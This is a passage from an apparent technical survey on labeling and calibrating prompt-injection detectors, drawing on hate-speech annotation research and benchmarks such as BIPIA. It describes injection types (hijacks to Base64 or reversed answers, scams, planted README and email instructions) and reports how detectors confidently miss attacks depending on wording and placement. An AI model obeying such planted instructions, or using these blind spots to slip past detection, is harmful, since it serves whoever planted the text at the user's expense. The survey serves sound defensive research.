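Developers who combine datasets also have to check definitions, because labels with the same name can mean different things. Fortuna and colleagues compared six datasets. In one, "aggression" is a type of hate speech, while in another it is a general category that includes politely worded hostility. The hate speech class from Davidson and colleagues was closer in vocabulary to Jigsaw's "identity hate" than to the hate speech in an earlier Twitter dataset, which also covered tweets that defend sexism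 or support certain hashtags. Injection datasets have also defined "malicious" in different ways.

### Dialect errors after a split

Splitting the label did not remove the dialect problem. Sap et al. trained one classifier on Davidson et al.'s three-class data and another on Founta et al.'s four-class data. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and compared false-positive rates across dialects, treating the annotators' labels as correct.

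| Training data | Label | FPR, African American English | FPR, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Most of the errors on African American English were in the broader label of each pair. With separate labels, a platform could avoid most of these errors by removing only hate speech, but it would miss the hateful tweets that the classifier had labeled offensive. The true error rates may be higher than the table shows, because the annotators' labels were also biased. In the three-class data, the "offensive" label had a correlation of 0.42 with African American English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019)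 found racial bias in all five Twitter datasets it examined.

Giving annotators more context reduced the bias. Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, annotators answered yes 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race.

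### Several questions combined into one scale

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, combined the two approaches. Annotators chose from graded answers to ten questions about each comment, on points such as insult, disrespect, violence and genocide. A statistical model then turned the answers into one score, ranging from supportive speech to calls for genocide. The data covers 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators.

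The model belongs to a family named after the statistician Georg Rasch, which is common in educational testing. For comment *n*, question *i*, rater *j* and answer level *k*, it is

log(*p*_k / *p*_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

The left side is the log odds that the rater chooses level *k* instead of the level below. θ is the comment's hate speech score, and δ is the question's difficulty, which is high if only extreme comments get a high answer. α is the rater's severity. A severe rater is *less* ready to call something hateful, because the term comes from exam marking, where a severe examiner gives low marks. τ is the extra difficulty of reaching level *k* from the level below.

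If the only answers are no and yes, τ can be left out. Take a comment with θ = 1 and two invented questions. The model gives these chances of a yes:

| Question | Rater A (α = 0) | Rater B (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it insulting? (δ = −1) | 88% | 73% |
| Does it call for violence? (δ = 2) | 27% | 12% |

In practice, the answers are known and the model estimates the score, θ, from them. Suppose a rater says yes to the first question and no to the second. The best estimate of θ is the value at which the chances of a yes to each question add up to one, the number of yeses the rater gave. For rater A this is 0.5, where the chances are 82% and 18%. The same answers from rater B give 1.5, because B says yes less readily.

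The model can estimate a rater's severity only if raters score some of the same comments. Otherwise, a rater who gives low ratings might be severe or might have received mild comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each comment to four raters in different combinations, and each rater also got six comments from a shared reference set. Raters earned $7 for 26 comments, about 27 cents each, while Founta and colleagues had started at half a cent per tweet.

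A classifier that predicted the ten answers and then combined them was only slightly more accurate than one that predicted the score directly, with an average error of 0.849 points on the scale compared with 0.861. The main benefit of predicting the answers is that a user can see which ones produced a score. The results are also another reason to distrust label names, because Jigsaw's "identity attack" score, whose name sounds closest to hate speech, had a correlation of 0.42 with the new scale, compared with 0.66 for Jigsaw's general toxicity score.

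A Rasch scale would suit injection less well. When the same raters answer the same questions, the estimate depends only on the total of their answers, not on which questions they scored high. This matters little if the questions form a rough order. In the hate speech data, all ten were positively correlated, and comments that call for genocide usually call for violence as well. The injection properties have no such order. A Rasch model, like a count of yeses, would give the same score to the password-stealing README, which does harm without addressing the assistant, and the book promotion in (c), which addresses the assistant but does little harm.

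### How far the analogy holds

Toxicity detectors and prompt injection detectors both learn to rely on surface cues instead of what developers want to find. The cues are slurs and identity terms for hostility, and commands and words such as "ignore" for attacks. Adding harmless examples that contain these cues should help with prompt injection too, and some examples could take little effort to collect. Dixon and colleagues used published articles, and a developer could similarly use installation guides archived before AI agents existed, which are full of commands but too old to contain instructions planted for an agent. These guides would not help with formats that only modern tools produce.

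Toxicity and prompt injection differ in what makes a label correct. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment partly by whether it is likely to make people leave a discussion, so readers' reactions are part of the definition. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers on the share of raters who called a comment an attack, so a comment that seven of ten raters called an attack got the label 0.7 instead of 1. Their classifiers became better even at predicting the majority's view. An average would mean much less for the README in (a). If seven of ten annotators assume that the user asked for a summary and three assume "set up this project", a label of 0.7 reflects their guesses about the request. Showing annotators the request would help, whereas adding more annotators would not.

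Toxicity also depends on facts outside the text. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) derived eight facets of hate speech from 98 definitions and from interviews, including the speaker, the target and the context. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) relabelled 300 texts under three readings. The first considered only the words, the second allowed for a harmless context, and the third assumed that the speaker belonged to the group mentioned. The majority label for a text could change with the reading. Injection annotators could similarly label each text several times, assuming a different plausible request each time.

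The larger difference is that attackers can disguise an injection more freely than an insult. People who post abuse also try to get past filters, and Kennedy and colleagues designed their list of slurs so that they could update it as coded language changed. But an insult has to be clear to the person it targets, while an injection only has to work on the model, so its author can encode it, hide it from people or word it as routine business. Separate labels can give the attacker more options. If a system blocks a text only when the detector flags all three of an instruction, a mismatch with the request and harm, the attacker needs to disguise only one of them.

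A small trial of the labels, like the one by Founta and colleagues, would be useful for injection too, but it has to include benign texts. In a sample of only attacks, "addresses the assistant" and "falls outside the user's request" would often occur together, so a developer might merge them. The two labels differ on the harmless version of text (d), the user's own reminder to send a file, which addresses the assistant but falls within the request.

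Developers can also label the cue itself. Civil Comments, a later Jigsaw dataset, has toxicity labels for about 1.8 million comments from news sites. Annotators also recorded which genders, races and other identities were mentioned in about 450,000 of those comments, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). Researchers can therefore measure how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless comments that mention a given group. Labels for commands in benign tool outputs would let developers measure false alarms on those outputs in the same way.

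## Why annotators disagree, and what label design changes

A detector can't learn a consistent rule from labels that people apply inconsistently. Splitting one label into several properties might make annotators more consistent, because each question is narrower, but it also gives them more to disagree about. Most of the evidence again comes from research on toxicity and hate speech.

### Agreement corrected for chance

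Raw agreement is the share of texts that two annotators label the same way. It can be high even if both are guessing: two people who each say "benign" at random 90% of the time will match on 82% of texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e).

Here *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

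Suppose two annotators label 100 tool outputs from each of two collections.

| | Many injections | Few injections |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "injection" | 45 | 5 |
| Both say "benign" | 45 | 85 |
| Only annotator A says "injection" | 5 | 5 |
| Only annotator B says "injection" | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the collection with few injections, each annotator labels 10 texts as injections. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The low value reflects a real problem, since the annotators agreed on only five of the 15 texts that at least one of them flagged.

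But kappa also falls as attacks become rarer, even if the annotators are just as careful. If each independently labels 95% of attacks and 95% of benign texts correctly, kappa is 0.81 when half of the texts are attacks, 0.61 when a tenth are, and 0.14 when one in a hundred is. This makes kappas hard to compare between collections with different proportions of attacks. A developer who wants to test annotators also needs a sample with far more attacks than ordinary traffic contains.

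Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. It averages the agreement over all pairs of annotators and calculates chance agreement from the overall share of each label.

### Where disagreements come from

Annotators can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the definition is vague, because they lack context, or because they judge the same facts differently. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) calls disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get more information, expertise or time. Differences of judgement remain even then. For the README in (a), disagreement about whether the script falls outside the request is reducible, because annotators who know the request can settle it. Two annotators who know everything about the book promotion in (c) might still disagree about whether it does harm.

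In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) sorted real disagreements by cause. Their dataset contains Reddit comments in six languages, and three people labelled each comment in the test set after reading the conversation before it. They first said whether the comment might be toxic. If it implied something toxic, they answered questions about the implication, such as whom it was about and whether it was negative. The table gives the study's five categories of disagreement, with hypothetical examples from prompt injection.

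| Category | Meaning | Example from injection |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator made a mistake | One annotator overlooks an instruction in white text |
| Orthogonal | The answers differ, but all are correct | A page contains two planted instructions, and each annotator describes a different one |
| Conditional | The disagreement follows from an earlier one | One annotator doesn't count the quotation in (b) as an instruction, and so skips the question about harm |
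| Subjective | The answers rest on different but valid readings | Annotators differ on whether promoting an overpriced book does harm |
| Disjunct | None of the other categories fits, usually because one annotator rejects another's reading | One annotator reads (d) as the user's own reminder, and another finds that reading impossible |

The researchers applied these categories to 47 English comments. All three annotators had agreed on what kind of claim the comment implied in 38% of cases. The researchers attributed the differences in another 11% to error and in 23% to orthogonal answers. They classed 15% as subjective and 13% as at least partly disjunct. More than half of the apparent disagreements on this question therefore did not reflect a conflict between the annotators' views.

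These figures probably make the labels look better than they were. The annotators classified their own disagreements after seeing each other's answers, and the sample included only comments where they had already agreed on the opening questions.

Agreement was also lower on the detailed questions than on the broad one. Averaged over the six languages, Fleiss' kappa was 0.42 for whether a comment might be toxic, 0.36 for whom the implication was about, 0.24 for the kind of claim, 0.14 for whether it was positive, neutral or negative, and 0.03 for whether it used a stereotype. Schouten and colleagues calculated the last four only on comments that all three annotators thought had a toxic implication, which left 19 to 62 comments per language.

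Skewed labels explain part of the low agreement. About nine in ten of the German, Dutch and Turkish implications were negative, and kappa for that question was slightly below zero in all three languages. But kappa was only 0.11 in English, where about 69% were negative, so the annotators also found the question difficult.

### Replacing one question with several

Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, compared a single label with a set of narrower questions. They were preparing to label MaNeCo, a collection of comments from a Maltese newspaper, and tested both schemes on 15 comments about migration. One group of 12 people read the definition of hate speech in Maltese criminal law and answered yes or no for each comment.

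Another group of 12 annotators recorded whether each comment's attitude was positive, negative or neutral, whom it targeted, and how the writer expressed it, for example through an insult, a stereotype, a suggestion or a threat. The researchers inferred the binary label from these answers, so the annotators never had to decide what counts as hate speech. A comment counted as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority or its members, and contained a suggestion or a threat.

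| Measure | Binary question | Label inferred from several questions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa, as published | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Randolph's kappa, as published | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The Fleiss' and Randolph's kappas appear to be swapped. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, which is 50% here. That gives (0.768 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.54 for the binary question and 0.69 for the inferred label. With two labels, Fleiss' kappa can't be higher than Randolph's, because its chance agreement is never below 50%. The correct Fleiss values are therefore probably 0.48 and 0.58. Agreement still improves, but by less than the published rise from "moderate" to "substantial".

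With only 15 comments, the difference could also be due to chance. If 12 people split evenly on a comment, 45% of the pairs agree. Making that comment unanimous would raise the average by 3.6 percentage points, so a little over two such changes could produce the whole difference. People in the multi-level group also agreed much less about how a writer expressed an attitude than about what the attitude was or whom it targeted. Some found it hard to avoid calling a comment negative just because they disagreed with it.

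Arhin and colleagues re-annotated texts from three toxicity datasets and found that adding labels did not generally improve agreement. They compared the original labels with new ones given under the three readings described earlier, and measured agreement as the share of texts on which all annotators gave the same label.

| Dataset | Original label | Words alone | Allowing for context | Speaker in the group |
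|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 62% | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Jigsaw | 71% | 82% | 64% | 65% |
| SBIC | 75% | 64% | 64% | 67% |

Only one of the nine new agreement figures is higher than the original. The comparison is unfair to the new labels because they included an "undecided" option and because unanimity becomes rarer as a group grows. On HateXplain, agreement fell from 81% with two annotators to 56% with five. The original HateXplain labels came from three people per text, and the new ones came from five. The SBIC comparison is closer because three people relabelled its texts and most of the original texts also had three annotators, but agreement fell there too.

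The researchers also had people label the SBIC texts twice, at least a week apart. The two who used a single label repeated their earlier answer 91% of the time, compared with 86% to 89% for the three who used three labels. These groups are too small to show which scheme makes people more consistent, and the most consistent person, at 97% to 99%, used three labels.

The two studies also split the label in different ways. In MaNeCo, annotators answered narrower questions, and a rule determined the verdict from their answers. Arhin and colleagues asked annotators for a verdict each time and changed only the assumptions. The four injection properties are closer to the MaNeCo scheme, although "obeying it would do harm" still requires a broad judgement.

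### Clear rules and personal opinions

Better instructions can raise agreement without adding labels. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a survey. In the prescriptive approach, they apply one set of rules whether or not they agree with it.

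The researchers tested the difference on 200 tweets from the hate speech data that Davidson and colleagues collected. Each person in three groups of 20 gave every tweet a single binary label.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria in detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

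Giving annotators the short definition worked no better than asking for their personal opinions. This makes the MaNeCo result harder to interpret, because its binary group also had only a definition, while the other group had a more detailed procedure. Some or all of the improvement may have come from the more explicit rules. A test of injection labels would need to give the single-label group equally detailed guidelines, including how to label quotations and harmless requests.

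The prescriptive approach suits most detectors, since an operator wants the same policy applied to every text. High agreement doesn't show that the policy is good. If the guidelines defined every instruction as malicious, annotators could agree almost perfectly and still mislabel the README in (a) as an attack. The descriptive approach is useful for finding out what users object to, for example whether they would mind an assistant passing on a book promotion.

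Both approaches lose information when developers keep only the majority vote. A text that three of five annotators call an injection gets the same label as one on which all five agree. This discards evidence of a mistake or a gap in the guidelines in a prescriptive project, and can hide the views of a minority in a descriptive one. Arhin and colleagues found that labels from Black annotators in SBIC differed from the final label 17.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% for white annotators, who had supplied 80% of the labels.

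Majority votes cause a further problem when there are several labels. Suppose three people label a planted instruction that the system should block only if it falls outside the request and would do harm:

| | Outside the request | Harmful | Should the system block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

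The majority answer is yes for both properties, so the system blocks the text, although two of the three annotators would have let it through. The developer can avoid this by keeping each annotator's answers, combining them in either order, and checking where the results differ.

### A dispute over BIPIA

Two researchers who used the BIPIA benchmark in 2026 disagreed about whether some of its planted instructions were attacks. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) divides the benchmark's text attacks into three groups. Task-irrelevant attacks ask for a different task, such as research assistance or sentiment analysis. Task-relevant attacks change how the assistant answers, such as by making it reply in Base64 or in reverse. Targeted attacks pursue a specific aim, which may be a scam but may also be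 advertising or entertainment.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas kept only seven of the 15 types of text attack in the benchmark's test half: scams and misinformation as a harmful tier, and the five task-relevant types as a "hijack" tier. Biswas dropped the task-irrelevant group and three targeted types, treating them as ordinary task instructions, such as recommending a book or summarising a report, which a detector is "arguably right to score low". On the full set, the detectors had scored attacked documents about the same as clean ones, and Biswas concluded that many of the missed attacks were harmless requests.

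Liu counted all of them as attacks. No detector except the BIPIA-trained PIGuard caught more than 39% of the task-irrelevant ones at a 1% false-positive rate. Sheltron caught at most 20% of the task-irrelevant ones, but 87% of the task-relevant attacks and 88% of the targeted ones. Its detection rate, averaged equally over the three groups, is at most 65%. Excluding the task-irrelevant group raises the same detector's average to 87.5%.

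A book recommendation, text (c) in the four-property table, falls outside the user's request but does little or no harm. On the text alone, Biswas has a reasonable case, because a request to recommend a book could appear in any friendly email, and a detector that flagged every such request would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. But an assistant that obeys the request is taking orders from someone other than its user. Yi and colleagues say the task-irrelevant group is meant to interfere with the user's task, which can be a nuisance even when the added work is harmless.

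With a single label, each researcher has to settle this question before counting anything, and the data don't record how they settled it. Suppose 100 tool outputs contain 10 harmful planted instructions, 20 harmless ones unrelated to the request, and 70 benign texts. One annotator labels every instruction outside the request as malicious, and another labels only those that do harm. Neither makes a mistake, but they agree on only 80 texts, and their kappa is 0.41. If both answer the two questions separately, they can agree on every text. Anyone who uses the data can then count the 20 disputed texts as attacks or leave them out.

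Two labels don't reproduce every choice Biswas made. Like the book recommendation, an instruction to answer in Base64 falls outside the request and contains nothing harmful, but Biswas dropped the recommendation and kept the Base64 instruction in the test as a hijack. Reproducing both choices requires either a broader definition of harm that includes giving the user an answer they can't read, or another label for instructions that change the form of the answer.

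The wording of a question can produce similar gaps in a detector. Liu gave two general language models a prompt that focused on actions and excluded ordinary requests between people. One model, Qwen, caught 69% of BIPIA's passive code attacks, which spy on the user, and 61% of its active ones, which damage the system, but only 1% of the task-relevant attacks. Liu tried only one prompt, so a different one might have closed some of this gap.

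### How often people agree about injections

Figures for human agreement on injection labels are rare, and the available ones mostly measure agreement on something else. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a high kappa of 0.851 for three annotators on 219 items. But the annotators saw the user's task, the planted instruction and a record of what the agent did, and judged whether the agent had complied, refused or carried on unaffected. They already knew where the injection was, so the figure doesn't show whether people could agree on which texts contain one.

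*Know Thy Enemy* (2026) comes closer to the properties discussed here. Three annotators checked machine-written explanations that listed the instructions in a text and whether each fell within the scope set by the system prompt. A majority vote settled disagreements. This tests whether people accept a proposed answer, which may be easier than finding the instructions and judging them unaided. The same applies to the experts who reviewed the targets that Gong and colleagues generated. The reliability check for PIAtlas rests on one author's labels.

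Even texts written as attacks can be hard to label. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on the email contest, a language model labelled submissions by whether they contained instructions or some indirect way to trigger the email tool. It labelled 15,873 as injections, 13,796 (about 43%) as unclear and 2,500 as not injections. Human annotators might have found more of them clear. A yes-or-no label would have forced all the unclear submissions into one class or the other.

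### The cost of asking more

Annotators take longer to answer several narrow questions than one broad one, and they make more mistakes when tired or hurried. Each person in the MaNeCo trial annotated only 15 comments, so the trial is weak evidence of how people would perform after a thousand. Detailed guidelines also add work. Röttger and colleagues note that annotators need training to apply long guidelines and time to consult them.

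More labels also leave fewer texts on which annotators agree completely. If two people agree on each of four properties 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they give identical answers to all four for 66% of texts. The effect was stronger in *ToxiREX*, where the researchers also compared whole implications. All three annotators matched on 4% of the 47 comments before any corrections, and on 43% after the researchers allowed for errors and orthogonal answers.

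Annotators can still disagree when a single "malicious" label is split into several properties, because each property has its own borderline cases. They may disagree about whether a polite suggestion is an instruction, or whether a message to "anyone processing this file" addresses the assistant. The source of these disagreements is easier to identify than with a single label, but someone still has to write a rule for each.

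A developer can reduce the work by asking some questions only when they apply. Schouten and colleagues let annotators move on as soon as they had judged a comment harmless. For injection, annotators could first say whether a text contains an instruction and answer the other three questions only if it does. If a fifth of the texts contain instructions, this takes an average of 1.6 answers per text instead of four. However, an annotator who overlooks a hidden instruction will also skip the other three questions, including whether it falls outside the request and whether obeying it would do harm.

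## When a score can be read as a probability

A score of 0.9 from a calibrated detector means a 90% chance that the text is an attack, but a detector that is well calibrated on one collection of texts can be far off on another.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the texts into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of attacks there. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more texts:

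ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) · |*a*_b − *s*_b|.

Here *n*_b is the number of texts in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of texts, *a*_b is the share of texts in the bin that are attacks, and *s*_b is the bin's average score. The table shows the calculation for an invented set of 200 texts.

| Score | Texts | Average score | Share of attacks | Gap | Gap × share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 120 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
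| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.10. This detector is overconfident at both ends. A quarter of the texts it scores around 0.95 are harmless, and attacks are twice as common among the texts it scores lowest as those scores imply.

A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. The invented set contains 65 attacks, which make up a proportion of 0.325. A detector that gave every text a score of 0.325 would therefore have an ECE of 0, but it couldn't distinguish attacks from harmless texts.

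Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, used a variant that compares a model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. They tested nine guard models, language models that classify requests or replies as safe or unsafe. Even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on replies, and the models tended to be overconfident.

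The standard remedy is temperature scaling. Let *z* be the difference between a detector's outputs for the malicious and benign classes, so that the score is σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). Temperature scaling replaces this with σ(*z*/*T*), where the developer chooses *T* to fit a set of labelled texts. A *T* of 2 turns a score of 0.95 into about 0.81. The scores stay in the same order, and none crosses 0.5.

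Using one temperature per model can greatly improve calibration. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found that it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 in six general-purpose language models used as content moderators. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), it reduced the ECE of a guard that outputs only a label from 4.3% to 1.5%. A guard that reasons before its verdict gave 99.8% of texts a score of zero or one, which left almost no room to tune a threshold.

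### Correcting for a different base rate

Suppose that half of a detector's training texts were attacks and that its scores are calibrated on such data. Of 1,000 texts that score 0.9, 900 are attacks and 100 are benign. The operator then uses the detector where only one text in 1,000 is an attack, so the ratio of benign texts to attacks rises from 1 to 999. For every 100 benign texts that score 0.9, there are then 900 / 999, or about 0.9, attacks. A text that scores 0.9 therefore has about a 0.9% chance of being an attack.

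The general correction uses odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. If *p* is the original score and *p*′ the corrected one, then

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)],

where π_train and π_new are the base rates in the training data and the new traffic. In the example, the odds change from 9 to 9 × (1/999) / 1, or about 0.009. The web application in *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance, offers hospitals the same correction for their local resistance rates.

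This adds the same constant, −6.9 in the example, to the log odds of every text. The order of the texts doesn't change, but a text needs an original score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being an attack.

The correction also requires the base rate in the training data, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out. PIGuard trained on 76,755 texts, of which 15,666, or about 20%, were injections. If its scores were calibrated on that mix, a score of 0.9 would mean a 3.4% chance of an injection in the new traffic instead of 0.9%, because a high score is stronger evidence when attacks were less common in training.

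Operators often don't have a detector's training data. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) describes replacing the training base rate with the average of the detector's calibrated scores on a labelled sample of the original kind of data. Operators can also label some local traffic and choose the constant that makes the average corrected score equal the observed share of positives. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) does this for medical risk scores. It is harder for injections because 10,000 labelled texts would contain only about ten attacks at a base rate of one in 1,000.

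### When the texts themselves change

The odds correction assumes that only the proportions of attacks and benign texts have changed, and that both kinds of text still look as they did in training. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift. If benign texts in the new domain resemble attacks more closely than the old ones did, a high score is weaker evidence of an attack, and the correction does not account for this.

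Shire and Kim's results for four subject areas show how large the difference can be. The table reports results for their DistilBERT detector at a threshold of 0.5. The last column is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of an attack.

| Domain | Attacks flagged | Benign texts flagged | Effect of a flag on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
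| Medical | 99.9% | 0.16% | × 620 |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% | × 100 |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | × 15 |
| Legal | 99.2% | 25.4% | × 4 |

These factors are rough, because each domain had only 250 benign texts and the legal false-positive rate varied greatly between training runs. But the base rate was the same in all four domains, so the odds correction would change nothing here. The benign texts in the legal set look more like attacks, and the attacks in the code set look less like those in the training data.

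A domain full of instructions, such as runbooks, is likely to break the assumption in the same way as the legal set if the detector treats commands as evidence of an attack. Temperature scaling wouldn't fix this either. On harmless texts that resembled attacks, one of Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detectors gave 32.1% a score of at least 0.9 and 62.8% a score of at most 0.1. An operator couldn't pick out the mistakes with such high scores by looking for scores near the middle.

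### Confident misses

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas measured how the scores of ProtectAI v2 and both Prompt Guard 2 models behave when the attacks change but the threshold stays the same. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a dataset from deepset, then applied it to five test conditions.

The first condition was the deepset data itself. The next two used emails and tables from BIPIA with an instruction added at the end. The instruction had harmful content in one condition and was a harmless-looking order to change the answer, such as by encoding it, in the other. The last two conditions were a set of jailbreaks and the harmless NotInject texts. The table shows the percentage of attacks missed and, for NotInject, the percentage of harmless texts flagged.

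| Detector | Threshold | Deepset attacks missed | Harmful instructions missed | Harmless-looking instructions missed | Jailbreaks missed | NotInject texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.028 | 54.8 | 65.0 | 69.3 | 13.6 | 46.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.004 | 53.2 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 1.0 | 19.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.021 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 8.3 | 13.0 |

The share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97%, but the detectors' average confidence that the missed attacks were benign stayed between 0.99 and 1.00. Biswas calls this confidence severity, the average of 1 − *p* over the misses, where *p* is the score. The missed attacks were also real threats. In Biswas's tests on two language models, the BIPIA attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

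Severity is high here almost by definition. An attack counts as missed only if its score is below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004, severity can't be lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks scored, on average, two to thirty times lower than the threshold.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it used a threshold of 0.5, so missed attacks could have scored almost that high. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 93% of about 42,000 attacks, and those it missed scored only 0.011 on average. Temperature scaling reduced the model's ECE from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised the missed attacks' average score to 0.29, but it could not move any of them past 0.5.

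Lan and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to give calibrated probabilities. Its ECE was 0.54, hardly better than the rescaled Prompt Guard's. GPT-5.5, prompted to estimate the probability of an attack, had an ECE of 0.22, which temperature scaling slightly increased. Attacks made up 88% of the test texts, so these figures don't show how large the errors would be in ordinary traffic.

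Confident misses also weaken the common safeguard of sending uncertain texts to a slower but better reviewer. Biswas argues that a missed attack with a score near zero would never reach the reviewer. Lan and colleagues' results support this. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, each of the three detectors had to send it more than 91% of all texts for the system to miss at most 1% of attacks.

### Why a low average error can hide missed attacks

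Biswas proves that ordinary ECE, which pools attacks and benign texts, can be close to zero even when a detector confidently misses attacks. Suppose a detector gives *m* attacks in a set of *N* texts a score of at most *e*. Each can add at most 1/*N* to the ECE, because its weight is 1/*N* and its score can differ from the truth by at most 1. Together they add at most *m*/*N*, which approaches zero as the number of benign texts grows. For example, 60 missed attacks among a million texts can raise the ECE by at most 0.00006. The detector's average confidence that the missed attacks are benign is still at least 1 − *e*.

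The study's main example is the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on BIPIA texts with harmful instructions. Its pooled ECE was 0.062, which looks good, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The second figure comes from comparing each attack's score with 1, so it measures how far those scores fall short of certainty.

Neither number is a good guide to calibration here. The set had 60 attacks among 838 texts, or 7.2%. A detector that scored every text 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated on this set, with a pooled ECE of 0, but its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. The 0.907 therefore shows that the model gives most attacks low scores, which could happen even with perfect calibration. The pooled ECE of 0.062 is only slightly better than the 0.072 of a detector that scores every text 0 and so never flags anything.

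Hu found a similar problem in content moderation. Of the five ranked models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled ECE, at 0.127, but it missed 54% of harmful texts, more than any other model. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on benign ones, because it flagged 85% of the benign texts with high confidence.

A missed attack can also mean either that the threshold was too high or that the detector's scores don't separate attacks well from benign texts. Biswas prompted a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to act as a detector, and it missed 80.5% of the harmless-looking instructions at its fixed threshold. But its AUC was 0.91, so it usually scored attacks above benign texts, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them. The three trained detectors had AUCs of 0.42 to 0.63 on the same attacks, and they still missed at least 96% after Biswas reset their thresholds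 using clean BIPIA texts.

### What the scores respond to

To find out why the detectors missed these attacks, Biswas tested harmful and harmless-looking instructions, each on its own and after an ordinary document. The table gives the average scores.

| Detector | Harmless-looking, alone | Harmless-looking, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
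| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful wording rather than to the presence of an inserted instruction. All three scored harmful instructions higher than harmless-looking ones inside documents. But the conclusion is clear only for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, which scored harmful instructions much higher both inside documents and alone. ProtectAI v2 scored harmless-looking instructions higher when they stood alone.

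Placement mattered more for ProtectAI v2, whose average score for harmless-looking instructions fell from 0.523 to 0.070 when they came after a document. Length doesn't explain the drop, because the average score was 0.007 when Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of coherent text but 0.600 with neutral padding of the same length.

A new domain could therefore change these two detectors' scores for different reasons. More benign texts that sound harmful would mainly affect Prompt Guard 2, while longer coherent documents around the attacks would mainly affect ProtectAI v2. An operator can't tell from the label "malicious" which change to expect.

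### Why one correction can't repair a mixed score

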